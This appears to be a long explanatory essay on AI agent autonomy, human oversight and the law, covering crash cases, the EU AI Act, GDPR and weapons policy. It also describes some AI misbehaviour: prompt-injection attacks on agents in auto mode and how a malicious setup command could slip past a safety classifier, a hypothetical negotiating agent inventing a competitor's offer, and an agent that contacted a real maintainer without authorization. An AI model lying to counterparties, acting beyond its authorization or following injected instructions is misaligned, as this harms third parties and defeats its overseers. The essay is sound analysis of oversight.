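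The comparison leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. At one company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, which suggests that the interruptions are tolerable there.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, and auto mode may do worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of ambiguous cases in which auto mode missed most of the actions it should have stopped.

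Prompt injection is a separate danger, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks, ten times each, on three Claude models running in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded without auto mode, so the result mostly shows how well the models themselves resisted the attacks. The sample was also small. If one type of attack in 50 could succeed, a test of 72 types would still miss all of the successful ones about a quarter of the time.

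Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation of the security claims. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell users to download some files with a particular program before running the tests. If that program steals data, the command still looks like an ordinary part of the setup. He therefore looks for ways to set limits in advance, by running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

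### Reviewing the result

Many people rely on checking the agent's work afterwards. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 73.9% said they manually review the agent's changes. Code suits this method because programmers can test it and go back to an earlier version.

In 41% of the sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Baumann and colleagues found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in this code as in code that people wrote themselves. The agents may not be responsible for the whole gap, because developers may give them different kinds of projects from those they write by hand. But whatever review took place didn't remove the gap. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Either better work by the agent or less scrutiny by developers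 could explain the difference.

Review also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the nearly one million actions sampled in its February study, or about 8,000, were irreversible.

### When the other person has to act too

A customer service agent deals with customers on behalf of a company, its principal. The company writes the rules, which may or may not allow what a customer requests. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a version of this job where the customer also has to do some of the work. For example, when a customer's mobile data stops working, the agent can look up her account and switch on roaming, but only she can turn off airplane mode on her phone.

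The benchmark has 114 such tasks, and another language model plays the customer. It has 30 tools for reading and changing the settings of a simulated phone. A task counts as solved if, for example, the data connection works at the end. Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks in a mode where the agent controls everything, including the phone:

| Model | Solved with the customer operating the phone | Drop from doing everything alone |
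|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 42% | 25 points |

The agents therefore failed many tasks that they could do alone, because they had to get somebody else to do part of the work. They also did better with a simulated office administrator who used her phone every day than with a retired librarian who was anxious about technology. These failures support treating shared autonomy as a separate design problem, at least for the models of early 2025.

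Newer models have largely closed that gap on this test. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that leading models now routinely solve more than 80% of the telecom tasks, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. At that score, having to work through the customer can cause the agent to fail very few tasks.

The customer is still software, though. The designers made it more reliable by giving it a narrow set of actions and having it respond to the agent's requests. A real customer may press the wrong button and report pressing the right one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in agent tests, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in an earlier version of the test with people to measure how differently the two behave. A score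 of 99% is good evidence that an agent can guide a cooperative customer, but much weaker evidence that it can guide a confused one.

Agents also still have trouble when they must first find the right information in a company's documents. On Sierra's benchmark for this, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 37.4% of the tasks on a single try and 20.6% on all four tries. If its failures were random, it would solve only about 2% all four times. So it solves some tasks dependably and nearly always fails others, and a company could try to learn which requests to pass to its staff.

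### Buying and bargaining for somebody else

In the phone test, the customer and the agent have the same goal, a working phone, but in a purchase or a negotiation the other side has a different goal from the agent's. Barres and colleagues note that their framework could also cover a negotiation over a subscription.

Suppose the shop owner tells her agent to renew her web hosting for at most €35 a month, and the hosting company would settle for €25. If the agent accepts a first offer of €35, it respects her limit but wastes €10 a month. The limit restricts what the agent can spend, but doesn't specify that she wants the lowest price she can get. Asking her to approve the €35 doesn't help either, because she doesn't know that the company would accept €25 and will probably agree.

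The owner could specify the goal better by telling the agent to get the lowest price, but the agent may then invent a cheaper offer from a competitor to achieve it. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, being able to give a machine a vague instruction to do well made people more willing to have it cheat for them. Here, the hosting company would lose money from the cheating. A screening tool that looks for deleted files and leaked data might not catch such a lie, so a designer would need a separate rule about what the agent may tell other people. The owner would also have to see the claim before it goes out, because she can restore a file from a backup but can't make the company forget a false statement.

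Agents already affect people who never agreed to deal with them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had interacted with a real software maintainer without authorization.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should always leave people some control. The paper ranks agents on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which of the available functions to use and when to stop. At the fifth, which the paper calls full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code.

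"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how more autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency. For some, such as efficiency, both benefits and risks grow. For safety, privacy and security, the paper concludes that the risks grow. It draws the line at the fifth level, where agents write their own code, because below that level developers can restrict which code an agent runs, for instance by blocking communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a breach that no developer foresaw. The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy that would offset this risk and prefers agents that remain partly under human control.

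They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared several warning systems and found the mistake. If a machine had been in sole control, there might have been nobody to catch it.

The definition of full autonomy covers either too much or too little. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so on the five-level scale they are already fully autonomous. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent in a sandbox doesn't do that as long as the sandbox works. On this second reading, they object only to agents without effective limits, which is much easier to defend.

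A more serious objection is that human control may not reduce the risk much. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands had formal control over every one. Anthropic similarly argues against rules that require a person to approve each action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial reason to say so, but the experiment supports it. The false alarm of 1980 is a poor model for this kind of control, since trained staff were examining one extraordinary warning rather than a long series of routine requests. However, Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override an agent, clear boundaries and methods to verify that it stays within them, not for approval of every step.

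A rise in risk also isn't a sufficient reason to reject a technology if the benefits rise faster. Mitchell and colleagues list possible harms and benefits without estimating how often they occur, so their analysis can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. They mention supporters of full autonomy who hope it would compensate for human error or, through artificial general intelligence, help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that even such a system should remain under some human control. This is convincing for an off switch or a limit on what an agent can access, because these take away little of the benefit. It is less convincing for control that requires a person's constant attention, because much of an agent's benefit is that its user can do something else.

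The evidence therefore supports Mitchell and colleagues on limits and the ability to stop an agent, but not on the idea that risk grows with every decision people give up. In the tests of dangerous commands, handing a decision to a classifier reduced the risk. They could still object that a classifier is another fallible model, and that people will trust it more the longer nothing goes wrong. This concern matters most when nobody is watching. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has people review the finished work in the morning. Until then, an off switch is of little use, and safety depends on the classifier and on what the agents can access.

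## Who is responsible in each case, and what does the law require?

A person who only sets a goal makes her choices before the system acts. A shop owner who leaves a coding agent running overnight chooses the agent, the task and the files it can reach. If it deletes a customer's order, she may be to blame for one of those choices, but she had no chance to refuse the deletion. If the agent had shown her the command and she had approved it, she would have taken part in the deletion, and the customer would have more reason to blame her.

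Sharing control therefore tends to increase a person's responsibility, but it may not increase her power to prevent harm as much. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands in one evening must also approve the next one, but she is unlikely to read it properly.

Setting only the goal doesn't protect anyone from legal liability, either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, but the tribunal held it responsible even though no employee had approved the message.

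Responsibility also depends on whether the case is criminal or civil. A criminal court decides whether someone deserves punishment, which usually depends on what that person knew, intended or carelessly ignored. A civil court decides who pays for the harm, and it can make the manufacturer of a defective product pay even if nobody was careless.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners who feared autonomous weapons came up with the principle that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that the principle won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely enough for engineers or legislators to apply it.

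A person's presence isn't enough, because she may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters. She may also lack information, for instance if her whole task is to press a button when a light goes on, or she may misjudge what the machine can do.

Their own account adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for everyday actions. In that theory, the process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons, and it has to be the person's own. Someone whose phobia stops her from going outside to help a stranger doesn't meet the first requirement, and someone who acts under brainwashing doesn't meet the second. For machines, these requirements become two conditions:

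- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system is able to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

A system can give correct results without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on the photos it had, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

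The reasons that a system tracks don't have to be its operator's. On one view, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's peculiar reading of them. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus would then fail to track the relevant reasons, even if its passenger is late and approves.

The tracing condition extends an idea about drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to react in time, but her responsibility goes back to the moment she chose to drink. With a machine, responsibility may go back to somebody else, such as a designer. A gap appears when no single person understands both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. For example, engineers may know the limits of a lane-keeping system but assume the driver will watch for them, while the driver knows she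 is responsible but overestimates what the car can do.

Meaningful human control doesn't require a driver. A driverless car can be under such control if it responds to the relevant reasons and at least one person at its company both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects. A car may not be under such control even when a driver is holding the wheel, if she has misunderstood what it does and its engineers assume that she alone is responsible. The theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer shared autonomy to full autonomy.

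Meaningful human control also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both conditions for such control, and that is why she is to blame.

The tracking condition is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. For example, the theory requires an engineer to decide how much weight a car should give to other drivers, but it doesn't provide the answer. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make the condition more specific for cars that people and software take turns driving in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*.

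### When the nearest operator gets the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that human operators can protect a technology in a similar way. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame even though she had limited control, and the system keeps its good reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and one report mentioned only further down that such control rooms were often badly designed. Managers had also known for weeks about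 trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to regain control. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them on other planes. Elish points out that under American certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

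Elish expects operators to take the blame mostly right after a widely publicised accident. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had been working for months, and the technicians couldn't have seen that anything was wrong.

Bystanders can also take the blame for an accident. Google reported that human drivers were at fault in nearly all the accidents involving its early test cars, but an unusual number of these were rear-end collisions. The test cars may have driven so cautiously that people behind them misjudged what the cars would do.

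Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that what she describes can happen but not how often. She acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, so the question is how much of the blame belonged to them.

### Two crashes and two kinds of court case

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch and intervene if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking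 to be disabled whenever its software was driving.

The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives out of court.

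On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's control of speed, but the software was still steering, so both were controlling the car when it crashed.

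Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. In early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

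| | Tempe | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the person in the car | Employee supervising a test car | Owner using driver assistance |
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Held responsible | The supervisor alone | The driver 67%, Tesla 33% |
| Result | Three years' probation | Tesla to pay about $43 million of $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages |

The courts were answering different questions after the two crashes, so the outcomes don't show that they became tougher on manufacturers in between. In a civil case, a jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, which it can't do in a criminal case against one person. Because Uber settled, no jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

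The Tempe case fits Elish's argument rather well. Vasquez had a job that people do badly, designed by her employer, and she was the only one convicted of a crime. However, she and McGee could probably have prevented their crashes by watching the road, so the blame they received was not entirely misplaced. The Miami jury could divide responsibility, which suits such cases better than a criminal conviction does, and it still assigned two thirds to the driver.

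### Who counts as the driver in Britain?

The British Parliament tried to settle such questions in advance with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. A car with driver assistance such as Autopilot doesn't meet this test, and the person in the driver's seat remains an ordinary driver with all of a driver's duties. For cars that do qualify, the Act separates journeys with a "user in charge" from journeys without one:

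| Vehicle | Who answers for the driving | What the person inside must do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver | Drive and watch the road |
| Self-driving, with a user in charge | The company that obtained the authorisation | Be ready to take over on request |
| Self-driving, with no user in charge | The authorised company, while a licensed operator deals with problems during the journey | Nothing |

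While the car drives itself, prosecutors can't charge the user in charge with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. She must still make sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity lasts until the end of a set transition period. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

The length of the transition period matters because drivers in simulators took up to 26 seconds to take over, and longer still to steer steadily. If the period is too short, a person could become criminally responsible for a car before she understands the traffic around it.

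Companies also commit an offence under the Act if their marketing is likely to confuse people about whether a car can safely drive itself. This addresses one of the complaints against Tesla, and it applies even if no one has crashed. But most of these rules don't apply yet. In 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

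### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
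- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system in a safe state.

These are mostly demands on the designer, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For software that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

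Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a high-risk system can probably run by itself for long stretches if someone can monitor and stop it. But a provider can't lawfully design a high-risk system that nobody can oversee.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

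Article 14 of the Act does not apply directly to cars, because they are on a list of products that the EU regulates mainly through separate laws for each sector. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, onto the same list.

### When does a human decision count?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for instance if the person explicitly consents or if the decision is necessary for a contract. In both cases she can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the outcome.

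The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has largely prevented companies from using the word "solely" to avoid the law by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision.

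The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so it didn't matter that somebody at the bank was formally involved. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected without having to object first. The Court left a German court to decide whether an exemption in national law allows this kind of scoring.

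The ruling makes it harder to use a person as a rubber stamp, but how often a bank follows the scores is an imperfect test of whether its staff use their own judgment. Careful staff will also nearly always agree with a very accurate score. Guidance from European data protection authorities sets a better test, requiring that the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

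In late 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states then dropped the change. The states were still negotiating the wider package in April 2026, and the old wording appears to remain in force.

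### Human judgment over weapons

For weapons, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. Operators need training and an interface they can readily understand, and those who authorise or use a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

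Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss two relevant positions. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that a person has to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that existing procedures for choosing targets can be enough, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. The directive is closer to Roorda's position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that a commander can be in control from a distance, but doubt that current procedures guarantee it. A commander would have to understand how the weapon behaves in that setting, including whether it can tell civilians from fighters and whether the enemy could tamper with it, and an order making her responsible doesn't give her that knowledge.

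The 2023 version appears to still be in force. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but a United Nations group of government experts is due to report to a conference in November 2026 on what such an agreement could contain.

### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Laws requiring human oversight of algorithms are widespread. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Citing his work, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also have such laws, though with less detail than the AI Act.

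Green objects that these policies require people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people can't reliably do. Green's second objection is that, by offering false assurance that this safeguard works, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms and shift the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the employee who handled the case. This is close to Elish's argument, except that here the law helps to put the blame on the employee.

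There is good evidence for the first objection. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Testers in Anthropic's experiment also failed to catch most problems, approving 86% of dangerous commands.

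But people do sometimes catch a system's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. A plausible reason is that they could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. A tester who sees an unfamiliar command has very little to compare it with.

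Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) respond to the problem by listing what an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the right information, self-control, and fitting intentions. Article 14 covers the first two fairly well. On self-control, it requires only that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely on the machine, but a tired employee may be aware of that tendency and still give in to it.

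Even a capable overseer can do harm if she checks the wrong cases. Suppose that a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 of them wrong. An employee who reviews them all notices 40% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones. Now suppose that she reviews only 100 decisions that applicants have contested, of which 30 are wrong:

| What she reviews | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
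|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 decisions | 20 | about 48 | about 78 |
| 100 contested decisions | 12 | about 4 | about 42 |

The reviewer makes the results worse when she checks every decision but improves them when she checks only the contested ones, even though her skill is the same. To break even when checking every decision, she could wrongly overturn only about 2% of the correct ones. The numbers are invented, and some errors matter more than others. Applicants will also not contest a loan that they should never have received. Still, the example suggests that a right to contest a decision can do more good than a duty to review every decision.

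A regulator could measure the real rates by mixing known errors into an overseer's work, much as Anthropic did with its testers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares this kind of testing with checklists, which take fewer resources but may approve oversight that doesn't work. Green wants to go further and require government agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the agency's case before the agency uses the algorithm.

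That order seems right. Green's evidence counts against laws that assume oversight works, but it doesn't justify removing people from the process. The hotline staff prevented mistakes that the software would have made alone.

### What other people can claim

Most of these rules govern the people who make or use a system. Those who chose neither the goal nor the system get much less, and what they get depends on how it affects them:

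| Rules | What an affected person gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review and a chance to contest a decision | Covers only solely automated decisions about her |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision | Covers only listed high-risk uses |
| British law on automated vehicles | Compensation from the car's insurer | Covers only injury and damage |
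| US product liability | A right to sue the manufacturer | She has to prove a defect |
| Directive 3000.09 | No right of her own | Protection depends on the military's own reviews |

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for the main elements of the decision and the AI's role in it (European Commission, *Article 86*). According to a manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court (Sozialministerium, 2025).

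Article 86's right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it isn't among the postponed parts in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the rules on which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is also postponed, and people who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

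The GDPR fills part of this gap. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough.

British law is the most generous to people injured by self-driving cars. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so she doesn't have to find out whether the software or the user in charge made the mistake. By contrast, Angulo and the Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict. The EU is also making such claims easier. A new directive treats software as a product for liability purposes and lets courts presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. Member states must put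 it into national law by 9 December 2026.

These rights mostly cover physical harm and decisions about a named person. When a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes in San Francisco, there was no crash and no decision about anyone's data. A driver who has to brake hard every morning for merging robotaxis has no claim unless she is hurt. Such harms are usually too small or too hard to trace for a lawsuit, and regulators can deal with them better.

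Since July 2026, a California law has allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, police had nobody to ticket. The law also requires companies to give emergency crews a direct line to remote staff, and to have their cars leave or avoid an area when officials order them to.
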